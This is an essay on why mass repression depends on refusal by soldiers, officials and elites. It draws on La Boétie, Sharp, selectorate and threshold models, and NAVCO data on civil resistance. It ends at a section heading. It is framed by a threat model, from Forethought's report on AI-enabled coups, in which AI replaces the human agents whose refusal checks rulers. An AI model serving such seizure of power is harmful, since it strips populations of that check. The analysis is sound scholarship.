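# Why mass repression has been hard to sustain: refusal by soldiers, officials and elites, and whether AI removes this check

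## What a repressive regime needs from other people

Rulers have always needed soldiers, informers and officials to repress a population, and those people could refuse. Artificial intelligence might come to do the same work, and a ruler who commanded it would no longer need their consent.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, starts from the premise that even dictators have historically needed military personnel to use force, civil servants to govern and a broad workforce to produce economic output. Philosophers have argued since the sixteenth century that rulers depend on other people. Whether that is true, and of which regimes, is a historical question that does not depend on AI.

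### Terms

A regime is the group that rules a state, together with the rules by which it holds power, and it can outlast any single leader. Mass repression is the use or threat of arrest, violence and surveillance against a large part of a population to keep a regime in power; jailing a single editor does not count. The security forces are the army, police, paramilitary units and secret police. Elites are the officials, officers, party leaders and business owners whose individual support a ruler needs, unlike that of any single conscript.

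Defection here means any withdrawal of cooperation by people the regime relies on. It includes a general changing sides and a clerk repeatedly losing files on purpose. The clerk is shirking, which means staying in the job but carrying out orders slowly, badly or not at all.

### Four kinds of work

A ruler needs people to watch the population in order to know whom to arrest. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, relied on informers who reported on their colleagues, neighbours and relatives.

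A repressive regime also needs people to coerce the population and people to administer it. In occupied Norway in 1942, for example, Vidkun Quisling, who headed the puppet government, tried to Nazify the school curriculum. In response, 83% of the teachers refused, went on strike or taught underground, according to *Renewing the Lineage of Nonviolent Movement*, Bhargava and Hanbury's review of the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's book *Civil Resistance*. Quisling's government arrested teachers and sent 500 of them to a concentration camp. It had police to make the arrests and guards to hold the prisoners, but the police could not teach the curriculum. Parents rallied to the teachers, and Quisling backed down.

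The fourth kind of work is producing revenue, which a regime needs to pay its police and clerks. Opponents of apartheid in South Africa used this dependence by doing enough economic harm to business owners that the owners broke with the government.

The amount of cooperation a ruler needs for each kind of work has always varied. Robert Helvey, a retired US Army officer, pointed out in *On Strategic Nonviolent Conflict* (2004) that a government with a nationalised oil industry depends less on the public for taxes. It still needs people to pump and ship the oil, but it can annoy many other people without losing that income. So a ruler can come to depend less on the population even if the population's wishes stay the same. Oil had this effect on revenue long before anyone proposed that AI would have it on the other work a ruler needs done.

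### The consent theory of power

According to the consent theory, rulers get all their power from other people's obedience. In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, written around 1552, Étienne de la Boétie asked how whole nations come to suffer under one man. His best-known answer is that the people as a whole give the tyrant his power. A tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, so he depends on his subjects to spy and use force for him. La Boétie argued that if they stopped serving him, he would fall without anyone having to attack him.

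The *Discourse* gives another answer, which is that the tyrant rules through a chain of agents who profit from his rule. Five or six men have his ear. Six hundred profit under them and maintain six thousand more, to whom they hand out provinces and the management of money. Below these are hundreds of thousands, even millions. La Boétie did not think guards kept a tyrant safe, since he believed more Roman emperors had been killed by their own archers than had been saved by them. The agents can bring the ruler down, but tyrannies last because everyone in the chain takes a share of the plunder, until almost as many people find tyranny profitable as would find liberty desirable.

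Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741) that governors have only opinion to support them, because force is always on the side of the governed. He conceded that a sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive his harmless subjects like beasts, against their inclination, but he thought such a ruler still had to lead his mamluks or his praetorian guards "like men, by their opinion". On this view, a despot can do without the consent of most of the population if he keeps the consent of those who are armed.

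Hume argued that fear is secondary to opinion, even when frightened people obey a ruler whose right to rule they reject. A tyrant could overpower only a few people by his own strength, so anyone who fears him really fears what others will do on his orders. That fear rests on a guess about those others' opinions, and the guess can change overnight.

The American scholar Gene Sharp built a system out of these ideas in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). Sharp (2013), in *How Nonviolent Struggle Works*, the authorised abridgement, contrasts two pictures of power. In the monolithic picture people depend on their government, and power is durable and comes from the top. In the social picture the government depends on people, and its power is fragile because they must keep replenishing it. He counts six sources of power:

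- authority, meaning people's voluntary acceptance that the ruler has a right to command;
- human resources, meaning how many people obey and assist, and how they are organised;
- the skills and knowledge of those people;
- intangible factors, such as habits of obedience or a shared ideology;
- material resources, including property, money, transport and communications;
- sanctions, meaning the punishments at the ruler's disposal.

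Sharp argued that each of these depends on obedience, even sanctions, which seem to be what a ruler falls back on when obedience fails. Punishing people requires others who obey the order to punish, and it secures compliance only if the people threatened respond to the threat. A man has obeyed if he walks to jail, but not if guards drag him there. Force can move or restrain people or take their property, but most commands require people to do something, and shooting men who refuse to dig a ditch does not get it dug.

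Sharp's ditch example is a good argument against a ruler who needs people to work for him. It is weaker against one who only wants the opposition gone, since he may only need to move people's bodies and hold them still. The argument against that ruler depends entirely on Sharp's other point, that someone has to do the shooting.

Sharp thought that withdrawing consent thwarts a ruler in proportion to how many people disobey and how much the ruler depends on them. A strike by a thousand tank drivers would therefore hurt a repressive regime more than a strike by a thousand poets. He listed seven reasons for obedience (habit, fear of sanctions, moral obligation, self-interest, identification with the ruler, indifference and lack of self-confidence) and thought that moral obligation and self-interest matter most for the ruler's own functionaries.

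Later writers turned the six sources into a simple picture for organisers. "Pillars of support", a term that Bhargava and Hanbury credit to the activist and scholar George Lakey, are the organisations through which the sources of power reach a ruler. *Pillars of Support*, a chapter by Popovic, Djinovic and colleagues (2007) in a training manual for nonviolent movements, lists the police, the military, the courts and electoral commission, the civil service, schools, organised religion, state-controlled media and business. If enough of these pillars give way, the government falls. Helvey added that any regime relies on some pillars more than others, which the image of equal columns tends to hide. For example, a bishop's defection may deprive a ruler of authority, but it does not by itself free prisoners.

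### The objection from structure

Sharp's theory divides society into rulers and subjects and includes little else. *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* (Martin 1989), a sympathetic review, objects that this makes obedience look like a series of individual choices, when much of it comes from structures that no individual can leave. Factory employees could in principle walk out and start production elsewhere, but any other site would belong to another owner, the police would evict them, and the old firm would hire replacements. The division into rulers and subjects also fits bureaucracies poorly, because nearly everyone in a bureaucracy has both superiors and subordinates. Workers who might strike against an oppressive government also differ in status, wages and ethnicity, and some owe the government favours or have compromised themselves by helping to repress a minority.

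Sharp used "consent" to cover both willing support and the submission of people too frightened to refuse. If people consent whenever they aren't physically forced, then "all government rests on consent" is nearly true by definition, and no historical case could count against it. A narrower claim is worth testing, which is that regimes that still had their weapons and money have fallen because particular people stopped doing particular jobs.

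Martin himself gave the best reply to the structural objection, in a note. Koen Koch had argued in 1984 that states have gathered so many sources of power into their machinery that losing popular support would hardly affect them. Martin answered that Koch had considered only people outside the machinery, whereas Sharp would include the functionaries, police and soldiers inside it among those whose consent the ruler needs. Even if millions of subjects are as trapped as the structural account claims, the ruler still falls if the agents of repression stop cooperating. Hume made the same point about the mamluks. Martin also allowed that consent theory works best where there is an obvious oppressor, as there is in the regimes discussed here.

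The reply succeeds, but it leaves a difficulty, because police officers live inside structures too. They have superiors, salaries, pensions and colleagues who might report them. An army is also a bureaucracy, with unusually harsh penalties for leaving. A commander can replace one conscript who refuses to fire about as easily as the factory replaces one striker. The narrower theory therefore has to explain how enough agents come to refuse at the same time. It also depends on the machinery of the state consisting of people, which Martin could take for granted in 1989.

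### How regimes fall

Regimes fall in at least five ways, and refusal does not play the same part in each.

In a mass uprising, large numbers of ordinary people refuse to comply. They strike, withhold taxes or fill the streets despite orders to go home. The security forces must then decide whether to clear the streets, and they may refuse too.

A coup begins when top officers turn on the ruler. The soldiers below them mostly obey, and tank crews go where their commander sends them. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A unit that stays in its barracks during a coup has also withdrawn its cooperation from the ruler.

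In an elite bargain, the people around the ruler withdraw their support and arrange either his departure or new rules for sharing power. Members of East Germany's Politburo planned Erich Honecker's removal in 1989 because they feared the results of his hard line against growing protests. Honecker himself voted for the motion because unanimous votes were the custom.

Armed defeat and foreign intervention can end a regime even if all its agents stay loyal, although soldiers on a losing side often desert. Rebel armies took Addis Ababa in 1991 and ended Ethiopia's military regime, and the Vietnamese army drove the Khmer Rouge out of Phnom Penh in 1979. Automating the agents would therefore leave these two ways for a regime to fall, even if it removed the other three.

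Actual cases combine these routes. *External Support for Nonviolent Action*, by Rivers, recounts how protests that began in Sudan in late 2018 grew into a nationwide movement. Omar al-Bashir lost power in April 2019, and a joint civilian-military council began a transition. That same spring, Algeria's president, Abdelaziz Bouteflika, faced huge demonstrations and promised to resign by the end of April. The protests continued, the military called for him to be declared unfit to rule, and the next day he announced that he would leave immediately. Gleditsch, Olar and Radean, in *Going, going, gone?* (2022), use Algeria to show how hard it is to name a single cause. The army forced Bouteflika out, but it probably would not have acted without the crowds. They compare the problem to how often doctors disagree about a patient's underlying cause of death.

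Their own solution was to ask only whether the leader left office, which is far easier to observe. But a regime can continue after its leader leaves. Ne Win of Burma stayed in office through many armed rebellions in the periphery, then resigned in the face of a largely nonviolent uprising in 1988, so they count the uprising as a success. The military kept power, however. Helvey records that when it lost an election in 1990, it ignored the result and arrested opposition leaders.

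### Starting repression and sustaining it

The case that refusal makes mass repression hard to sustain is much stronger than the case that it makes repression hard to start. La Boétie wrote that as soon as a man makes himself dictator, the ambitious and the greedy gather round him for a share of the booty. Twentieth-century rulers generally had no trouble finding people to staff a secret police.

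Sustaining mass repression is harder because people have to keep cooperating year after year, even when wages go unpaid, wars are lost and the crowds include soldiers' cousins. Sharp observed that more detailed control takes more assistance, and each additional assistant is another person who may stop. If, for illustration, there were a 5% chance each year that enough agents would refuse orders for the regime to fall, the ruler would probably survive this year and the next, but his chance of lasting twenty years would be 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. Real risks vary over time. They may shrink as a ruler removes unreliable agents and jump when a protest fills the capital, so some regimes can repress for decades even though repression is hard to sustain.

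A ruler may also decide not to order his troops to fire because he expects them to disobey. Counts of open mutinies miss these cases, so they understate how much the risk of refusal limits repression. Long periods without protest are ambiguous, because they don't show whether the troops would have fired on a crowd.

The evidence is of four kinds. Formal models are used to work out when a ruler's supporters would desert him, given assumptions about what they want and know. They can show that sudden collapse is possible, but not that it is common. Cross-national datasets record how often regimes have survived mass challenges and what their security forces did. The main one is NAVCO (Nonviolent and Violent Campaigns and Outcomes), which covers organised movements since 1900 that sought to remove a government, expel an occupier or secede. Its weakness, as Algeria illustrates, is that somebody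 has to decide what counts as success and what caused it. Case studies of soldiers, spies and officials come closest to explaining why a particular person refused or obeyed, but they are few, and participants often gave their reasons afterwards, when they had a motive to make those reasons sound good. Studies of digital surveillance are the most recent and bear most directly on whether machines have already reduced the number of people a ruler needs.

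## Formal theories of loyalty and sudden collapse

Social scientists have built formal models of both the loyalty of a ruler's agents and their sudden desertion. La Boétie thought that tyrannies last because the tyrant's agents share the plunder. But a rival could offer them the same plunder, so something else must keep them with the present ruler. Shared plunder also doesn't explain why agents who have taken their share for decades sometimes desert a ruler within days.

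### Why a rival struggles to buy the ruler's supporters

Selectorate theory describes a political system by the sizes of two groups. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) define the selectorate, S, as the people who have an institutional say in choosing leaders, and the winning coalition, W, as the smallest set of people whose support the incumbent needs to stay in power. In a one-party state, S might be the party's whole membership and W the thousand or so people who run the army, the police and the ministries. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), their book-length account of the theory, they treat membership of the selectorate as an opportunity to enter a winning coalition. When W is small and S is large, that opportunity is worth little, so people already in the coalition have a strong reason to stay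 loyal.

Suppose a ruler depends on a winning coalition (W) of 1,000 people drawn from a selectorate (S) of 1,000,000, and spends $100 million a year on rewards for the coalition, or $100,000 per member. A challenger asks one member to change sides and promises him a place in the next coalition. Nobody can make the challenger keep that promise after he wins, when he too will need only 1,000 supporters and can choose them from the same million people. If he chooses without regard to who helped him, the defector has a 0.1% chance of a place, and would be giving up a secure $100,000 a year for an expected $100 a year. A member who had hoped to keep his place for ten more years would want about $1 million in advance, and more to cover the risk that the challenger fails and the ruler has the defector shot.

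If S shrinks to 2,000, as in a junta that answers only to a small officer corps, and W stays at 1,000, a defector's chance of a place rises to 50% and his expected income after the change of ruler is $50,000 a year. He is much easier to tempt, although the coalition is no larger. On this theory, supporters' loyalty therefore depends on the ratio W/S, and a ruler gains by keeping the selectorate large, since every extra party member is a possible replacement for a disloyal minister.

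Raising W shrinks each supporter's share. In an electorate of a million where a majority decides, W is about 500,000, and the same $100 million comes to $200 a head. The leader will usually win more support by spending the money on roads or schools that everyone can use. This is why Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect leaders with large winning coalitions to put more emphasis on effective public policy.

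They accept in the book that reducing politics to two dimensions sacrifices detail and precision, and one of the lost details matters a great deal for repression. The 0.1% figure assumes that the new ruler draws his coalition at random, which no sensible ruler would do. A provincial party secretary may be as easy to replace as the figure suggests. But any new ruler will want the skill and command of the general whose tanks surround the capital, so that general's chance of a place in the next coalition might be better than even. A low W/S is therefore weakest at securing the loyalty of people like him, on whom a repressive regime most depends.

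The calculation also assumes that the ruler will survive if this one supporter stays. A minister who expects the ruler to fall within days anyway will expect to lose his $100,000 a year whether he stays or leaves. He might as well leave beforehand, when leaving may still earn him some credit with the other side. The ordinary soldiers and police who carry out the repression are also mostly outside W, so selectorate theory does little to explain when they would all refuse at once.

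### The guardianship dilemma

An army strong enough to protect a ruler can also remove him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. A ruler can make a coup harder by splitting the army into rival forces and promoting officers for loyalty, but this "coup-proofing" makes the army fight badly. In the older models, a ruler accepts a weak army while his own officers are the main danger, and builds a capable one when he expects a strong threat from outside the regime.

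Jack Paine, a political scientist, revised this account in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (2022). He pointed out that an army can be disloyal either by staging a coup or by declining to put down a popular uprising or a rebellion. He argued that a dictator fears a competent army mainly because it often survives a change of regime intact, so its officers have little reason to save him. That is a problem for the dictator even if none of them would lead a coup.

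Suppose, using invented numbers, that a commander values his position at 100 and loses it if he fights an uprising and the ruler falls anyway. Fighting also does him harm equal to 30, through dead soldiers, public hatred and the risk of a later trial. A professional army would win nine times in ten, so fighting is worth 0.9 × 100 − 30 = 60 to its general. If a new government would keep the army much as it is, standing aside is worth perhaps 80 to him, so he stands aside. A badly trained militia from the ruler's home region would win only six times in ten, so fighting is worth 0.6 × 100 − 30 = 30 to its commander. But a new government would disband the militia, so standing aside is worth nothing to him, and he fights. The ruler therefore has a 60% chance of survival with the militia and none with the professional army, even though the army would be more likely to win if it fought.

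If the rebels intend to shoot the entire officer corps, the professional general also gains nothing by standing aside, so he fights too. Paine concludes that a competent army stays loyal only against radical movements that threaten the existence of everyone in the regime's elite. Rulers will therefore put competence first only in narrow circumstances. This also implies that an opposition can weaken a ruler's protection by persuading his generals that they have a future without him. But the generals may remain powerful afterwards, as they did in Burma after 1988.

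Paine's argument improves on the selectorate calculation by explaining why some agents have better prospects under the next ruler than others. But in my invented example, as in the phrase "the army declined to repress", the army is a single actor. A real general who orders his troops to fire has to guess whether his colonels will pass the order on, and the colonels have to guess about one another.

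### Loyalty against competence

Rulers face a similar choice when they appoint people to inform them. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin 2026) models a dictator who doesn't know whether she is vulnerable at a given moment and appoints a lieutenant to find out. The lieutenant's competence is the probability, between one half and one, that he reads the situation correctly. The dictator can always protect herself by choosing a safe policy, but doing so lowers her payoff. She loses power only if she chooses the risky policy while vulnerable.

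A dictator's lieutenant may secretly favour the opposition. If he tells her she is safe when she is vulnerable, she takes a risk and loses power, and he may do well under her successor. If she survives, she finds out what he really knew and he loses his wage. A clever lieutenant is dangerous because he can tell when such a lie will bring her down.

Suppose the dictator is vulnerable 20% of the time. If a lieutenant with perfect information sees danger, he knows that lying to the dictator will bring her down. Another lieutenant is right only 60% of the time, so when he sees danger, the chance that it is real is (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4), or about 27%. If he lies, she will probably survive and catch him, so he has good reason to report truthfully even if he wants her gone. But his truthful reports will be wrong 40% of the time when she really is in danger.

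Repression worsens the choice between loyalty and competence over time. A dictator who crushes her opponents is less likely to face a challenge in the next period, but her record would make her a serious threat to whoever replaced her, so her successors are more likely to kill her. With more to lose, she cares more about loyalty and appoints less competent people, who give her worse advice. Egorov and Sonin argue that a perfectly rational dictator can end up in an "informational bubble" in this way, and they cite Mao's Great Leap Forward and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait as resulting mistakes. They note that an apparent counterexample, Franco's appointment of competent reformers late in his rule, in 1957–59, followed a drastic fall in repression.

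The evidence that rulers trade competence for loyalty is better than the evidence for the spiral. Egorov and Sonin list five empirical studies, published between 2015 and 2024, that found this trade-off in different settings. For the decline over time, they rely partly on famous disasters, which are a biased sample because badly informed dictators who didn't order disastrous invasions get less attention. They also cite evidence that autocrats pursue worse policies towards the end of their tenure. That fits the model, but it would also fit a simpler explanation, that rulers stop listening to others as they grow old and spend decades in power.

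Unlike models in which rulers choose mediocre subordinates, a 2015 model by McMahon and Slantchev, summarised by Egorov and Sonin, has the ruler appoint the most competent general available and keep him in check by underfunding him. The ruler still gives up military strength for loyalty, but through a poorly equipped army rather than a less competent general.

### How refusal spreads

An officer who is thinking of refusing an order will want to know how many others are refusing, because a lone mutineer faces execution, while a few hundred may only be forced to retire early. The sociologist Mark Granovetter built a theory on this kind of dependence in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He defines a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does. At that point, the person sees the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks.

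Suppose ten garrison commanders receive an order to fire on protesters, and each can see what the others do. Each commander has a threshold, the number of others who must refuse before he will, and the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The commander with a threshold of 0 refuses first. The commander with a threshold of 1 then refuses too. Those two refusals are enough for the commander with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten have refused.

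If the second commander's threshold rises from 1 to 2 and the other nine stay the same, the first commander still refuses, but nobody follows him because everyone else is waiting for at least two refusals. The ruler has to replace only one commander. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6, so a diplomat who knew all ten commanders would have correctly reported about the same level of discontent in both cases.

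Granovetter's example has 100 people in a square, each with a different threshold from 0 to 99, meaning the number of others who must riot before that person joins. All of them riot. If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced with someone whose threshold is 2, one person breaks a window and no one joins. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second. He meant to show that an outcome is poor evidence of what the people involved wanted.

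Granovetter also worked out a general rule for any distribution of thresholds, not only evenly spaced ones. Let r(t) be the share of people who have joined by time t, and let F(x) be the share whose thresholds are x or lower. Then r(t + 1) = F[r(t)], because the people who take part in the next round are those whose thresholds the current turnout meets. The process stops at the first point where F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this to 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, and changed only how widely the thresholds spread. As the standard deviation rises towards 12.2, the final number of rioters grows slowly to about six. Just beyond 12.2 it jumps to nearly 100, because a wider spread gives more people low thresholds, and there are now enough of them to draw in nearly everyone else.

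Chance also affects whether a crowd riots. Granovetter imagined a city whose population has evenly spread thresholds and sends random crowds of 100 people into the street. About 37% of these crowds would contain nobody willing to start a riot, and another 14% would produce only one rioter. A regime could therefore survive one protest and fall to the next without anyone changing their mind in between. Anyone who attributes the difference to some event between the two protests could easily be wrong.

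This extreme sensitivity may arise partly because the rule is so strict. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited Granovetter's model and found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make the collective outcome less sensitive to small changes in the group, and so easier to predict. Suppose that, in the second set of commanders, each of the two men with a threshold of 2 has a 10% chance each day of refusing after only one other commander has refused, because he is tired or has had a letter from home. The chance that at least one of them does so within a week is 1 − 0.9^14, or about 77%, and the others then follow. The gap in the thresholds therefore protects the ruler only if he can end the standoff quickly.

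The commanders' knowledge of each other matters as much as their feelings. In the first garrison, a ruler can stop the process by keeping the first refusal secret. In the second, a false report of a second refusal would lead the two commanders whose threshold is 2 to refuse. That would make three real refusals, and the rest would follow one by one until all ten had refused and the regime fell. Personal ties can have a similar effect. Granovetter gave the example of a man with a threshold of 50% in a crowd where 48 of 100 people have joined. If he knows 20 of the 100, 15 of those have joined, and he gives a friend's behaviour twice the weight of a stranger's, the weighted share who have joined is 52.5%, so he joins too.

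The ruler's easiest remedy would be to replace the commander whose threshold is 0 with someone who would never refuse, and to do so before the crisis. Nobody would then refuse first, so the other nine would obey even though they felt no differently. But the ruler would have to know which of his ten commanders to replace.

### Hidden opinions

People who live under a repressive regime have good reasons to hide what they think of it. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification, which means expressing a preference in public that differs from the one held in private. He used it to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including the people who carried them out. East Europeans who despised their governments had kept quiet or joined in the official praise. Because each of them heard the others doing the same, the governments looked invincible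 and an uprising seemed to have little chance.

In the threshold model, preference falsification can hide how close a regime is to collapse. Suppose the police arrest the nephew of the second garrison's commander, whose threshold we raised to 2, and his anger lowers it back to 1. He salutes as usual, so the regime looks the same as it did the week before, but it can now lose all ten garrisons over a single order. A long calm can therefore end in sudden collapse, and outsiders can tell very little from the calm about how near the collapse is. The ruler can't tell much either, especially if he has chosen his informants for loyalty.

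Kuran's account is easy to fit to any outcome after the fact. If a regime falls, the explanation is that people were hiding their opposition, and if it survives, that too few were hiding it or their thresholds were too high. To test the account, researchers have to measure private opinions before the outcome is known.

In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) measured whether students in Hong Kong hid their political opinions in 2016. They asked 790 students directly whether they supported violence in pursuit of Hong Kong's political rights, and 22% said yes. They gave another 786 students a list experiment, in which people report only how many statements on a list they agree with, so that their opinion on any one statement stays hidden. This method put support for violence 17 percentage points higher. It made no significant difference to support for independence,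 which 46.5% admitted when asked directly, or to unfavourable views of the Chinese Communist Party, which 92% admitted. The students hid the opinion they thought dangerous and were open about the others. Hong Kong's government still protected speech at the time, so people in harsher places presumably hide more, though they may also be less willing to trust a researcher's list.

### An experiment on protesters in Hong Kong

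In the threshold models, people become more willing to act as more of their fellows do. Economists call such decisions strategic complements, or strategic substitutes if people become less willing instead. Many recent models of protest assume complements. Cantoni and colleagues tested that assumption on a real protest, the march that Hong Kong's democrats held every year on 1 July, in a larger study that included the list experiment.

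A week before the 2016 march, the researchers surveyed students at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They asked students whether they planned to march and what percentage of the other students surveyed planned to, and paid a small bonus for accurate guesses. About 17% planned to march. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of the students this figure and reminded them of their own guess. They told the rest nothing about others' plans. All the students then guessed how many would actually march, and two weeks after the march they reported whether they had gone. In all, 1,234 students from Hong Kong completed all three stages.

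The same figure implied a larger crowd than expected for students who had guessed below 17% and a smaller one for those who had guessed above it, so the researchers analysed the groups separately. The numbers of marchers given below are calculated from the percentages they report.

| | Had guessed below 17% | Had guessed above 17% |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 873 | 361 |
| Effect of the news on expected turnout | up 4.5 points | down 9.5 points |
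| Marched, without the news | 10 of 288 (3.5%) | 1 of 113 (0.9%) |
| Marched, with the news | 8 of 585 (1.4%) | 18 of 248 (7.3%) |

Students who learned that more of their fellows planned to march than they had thought became 2.1 percentage points less likely to march, while those who learned that fewer planned to became 6.4 points more likely to. Across both groups, the researchers estimated that each extra percentage point of expected turnout lowered a student's own chance of marching by about half a point. They warned against reading this figure too literally, because the news also changed what students expected of Hong Kong's population at large.

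Only 37 of the students marched, so the results depend heavily on a few individuals. The fall of 2.1 points is statistically significant only at the 10% level. The rise of 6.4 points is much more secure, but it depends on a comparison group in which only one of 113 students marched. If four had marched, matching the rate in the other comparison group, the rise would have been about 3.7 points. Still, both effects point toward students treating others' turnout as a substitute for their own, and the usual sources of error would have produced the opposite result. Students who wanted to please the researchers, or who took a large crowd as a sign of a worthwhile cause, would have been more likely to march on hearing that others were going. Attendance was self-reported, but the list experiment suggests that the students were willing to be honest about peaceful opposition.

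Cantoni and colleagues found suggestive evidence for several explanations. Some students may have thought that the march needed only a certain number of people, and stayed home if they expected enough others to go. Altruistic students were more likely to march, which fits this explanation. Students also believed that a larger march was more likely to succeed but also more likely to provoke a violent crackdown. And some may have marched to show their friends how committed they were, since joining a small march shows more commitment than joining a large one. Consistent with this, the students who turned out after lowering their estimate of the crowd had more strongly anti-authoritarian friends than other marchers had.

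These findings are compatible with threshold models. Granovetter had allowed for a cautious person who joins a riot when half the crowd has joined and leaves when 90% have, for fear that so large a riot will bring reprisals. He added that with such people in the crowd, its size may rise and fall without ever settling. The experiment also changed what students expected others to do the next day, whereas the garrison commanders respond to refusals that have already happened. It does show that news of a larger crowd can discourage people, so an opposition movement that exaggerates its expected turnout may be keeping some of its supporters at home.

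A soldier who refuses alone is in serious trouble, whereas a student who marched almost alone ran little extra risk, because the Hong Kong government tolerated the march. The researchers expected that others' turnout would more often encourage people to join in one-off uprisings that either topple a dictator or end in defeat, and in places where all protest is illegal, because a crackdown is then certain and a larger crowd lowers the risk to each person. That seems right, but protests can move from one category to the other. The Monday demonstrations in Leipzig in 1989 went ahead for weeks at a modest size, under threat of a crackdown, before they drew the huge crowds that preceded the fall of the Berlin Wall.

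Soldiers may also be tempted to leave refusal to others. A commander who is confident that his nine colleagues will refuse can obey, or report sick, and still be rid of the ruler. If all ten are equally confident and reason the same way, the troops fire. So soldiers might not refuse even when they all privately want the ruler gone and know that the others do too.

### What the threshold models assume

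Granovetter took people's thresholds as given. He regarded them as specific to a situation, so an officer who would refuse to shoot students might readily shoot separatists. Thresholds can also change during an event. Granovetter noted that the arrival of a large police force at a riot makes taking part riskier, but may also make it more attractive to people with certain political views. A ruler who sends reinforcements therefore changes people's thresholds, possibly without knowing whether he is raising or lowering them.

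Thresholds are also very hard to measure before anyone has acted. Researchers can infer them afterwards from the order in which people joined, but thresholds inferred this way cannot explain the outcome, because they are derived from it. Granovetter described an attempt by David Dozier (1977) to avoid this problem, using data from 23 Korean villages on the month in which each woman first used family planning. Dozier estimated from 18 villages how women's thresholds depended on their characteristics, then predicted what would happen in the other five. The threshold model did worse than ordinary statistical methods when the characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, and much better when they explained more than half. Granovetter cautioned, however, that some of the characteristics could not have been measured before the period studied. Officers would be much harder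 to survey than villagers, because an officer who reported a low threshold would be admitting a readiness to mutiny.

The models also leave out most of the people and options. Egorov and Sonin acknowledge that a tractable model can include only a few actors, and that everyone else is left without agency. Their lieutenant can lie or tell the truth, but he cannot go to the newspapers or emigrate. The ten commanders can likewise only obey or refuse, yet much defection is shirking, which fits neither category. A commander who marches his men to the wrong square, or sends them out without ammunition, has deprived the ruler of his garrison, but his colleagues may hear only that he carried out the order. If they count him as obedient, his defection doesn't bring them closer to their own thresholds. A ruler can then lose the use of much of his army without setting off the chain of open refusals that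 the threshold model describes.

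## What the records of mass campaigns show

The threshold models explain how an army could desert a ruler within days, but not how often unarmed people have beaten a government that had an army. Erica Chenoweth set out to count such victories in 2006, while finishing a doctorate on terrorism. Chenoweth had attended a workshop where the case in the readings that civil resistance could be more effective than armed revolt rested mostly on famous successes, such as Serbia and the Philippines. Chenoweth suspected that these were outliers, given the failures in Hungary in 1956, Burma in 1988 and Tiananmen Square. Another participant, the political scientist Maria Stephan, challenged Chenoweth to design a study that would test the argument, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy*. Chenoweth and Stephan built the NAVCO dataset over the next few years.

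### How NAVCO was built

The first version of the dataset covered 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth (2008) counted a movement as a campaign if its members openly kept up actions such as strikes, marches or attacks to achieve a political goal. It could last days or years, but it had to have recognisable leaders, which ruled out spontaneous riots. Its goal had to be "maximalist" (removing a government, expelling an occupier or seceding), which excluded the American civil rights movement. The dataset still included about ten campaigns with other goals, such as those against apartheid.

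Harvard Magazine gives the minimum size as 1,000 participants, and *Accounting for Numbers*, by Dahl, Gates and colleagues, gives about the same minimum for a later version of NAVCO. The threshold for armed campaigns was much higher, because Stephan and Chenoweth took most of them from an existing database of civil wars that requires 1,000 battle deaths. They drew the nonviolent campaigns from the scholarly literature, checked them against encyclopedias and case studies, and asked experts which ones they had missed. They classed a campaign as violent if it had used a significant amount of violence.

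A campaign counted as a success if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome. *The Success of Nonviolent Resistance Campaigns*, the opening chapter of Chenoweth and Stephan's (2011) book on the same data, instead sets the time limit at one year from the campaign's peak. Campaigns that won large concessions, such as regional autonomy or a dictator's replacement without an election, counted as limited successes. All others counted as failures, including those still going on in 2006.

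Under these rules, India's independence movement counts as only a partial success, because the British took more than a year to leave. The Greek resistance to Nazi occupation does not count as a full success, because the Germans withdrew after losing to the Allies. Stephan and Chenoweth treat Burma's 1988 uprising as a failure, but Gleditsch, Olar and Radean count it as a success.

### The main result and the proposed explanation

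Stephan and Chenoweth found that 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Secession was an exception, as no nonviolent campaign for it succeeded and only four of 41 violent ones did.

They argue first that nonviolent campaigns are easier to join than armed ones. Someone can join a march and be back at work the next day, but a guerrilla needs training and a weapon and usually has to give up civilian life. Dahl and colleagues put the median number of active participants at 100,000 for nonviolent campaigns and 4,000 for armed rebellions. Chenoweth and Stephan argue that larger numbers make a campaign harder to crush, let it disrupt more of the economy, and lead some of the regime's supporters to change sides. Soldiers have more qualms about shooting unarmed people than about shooting rebels. Defecting to a nonviolent movement is also less risky for them,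 since armed rebels may kill soldiers who surrender.

The evidence for the last step, from participation to changes of loyalty, is weaker. Stephan and Chenoweth recorded a defection by the security forces only where those forces failed on a large scale to carry out the regime's orders. In a regression on 267 campaigns, nonviolent methods were associated with about 50% higher odds of defection, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among successful campaigns, security forces defected in about 52% of the nonviolent ones and 32% of the violent ones. Stephan and Chenoweth suggested, plausibly but without measuring it, that civil servants and other civilians may have changed sides where soldiers did not, as in many of the revolutions of 1989.

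They also looked at 234 campaigns that governments had met with violence, and reported that the nonviolent ones were more than six times as likely to succeed. The figure is a ratio of odds, so it exaggerates the difference in success rates. If a violent campaign had a 20% chance of success and an 80% chance of failure, its odds would be 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 6.39, the exact estimate, gives a nonviolent campaign about a 61% chance of success, which is still three times as high.

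### Failures that nobody recorded

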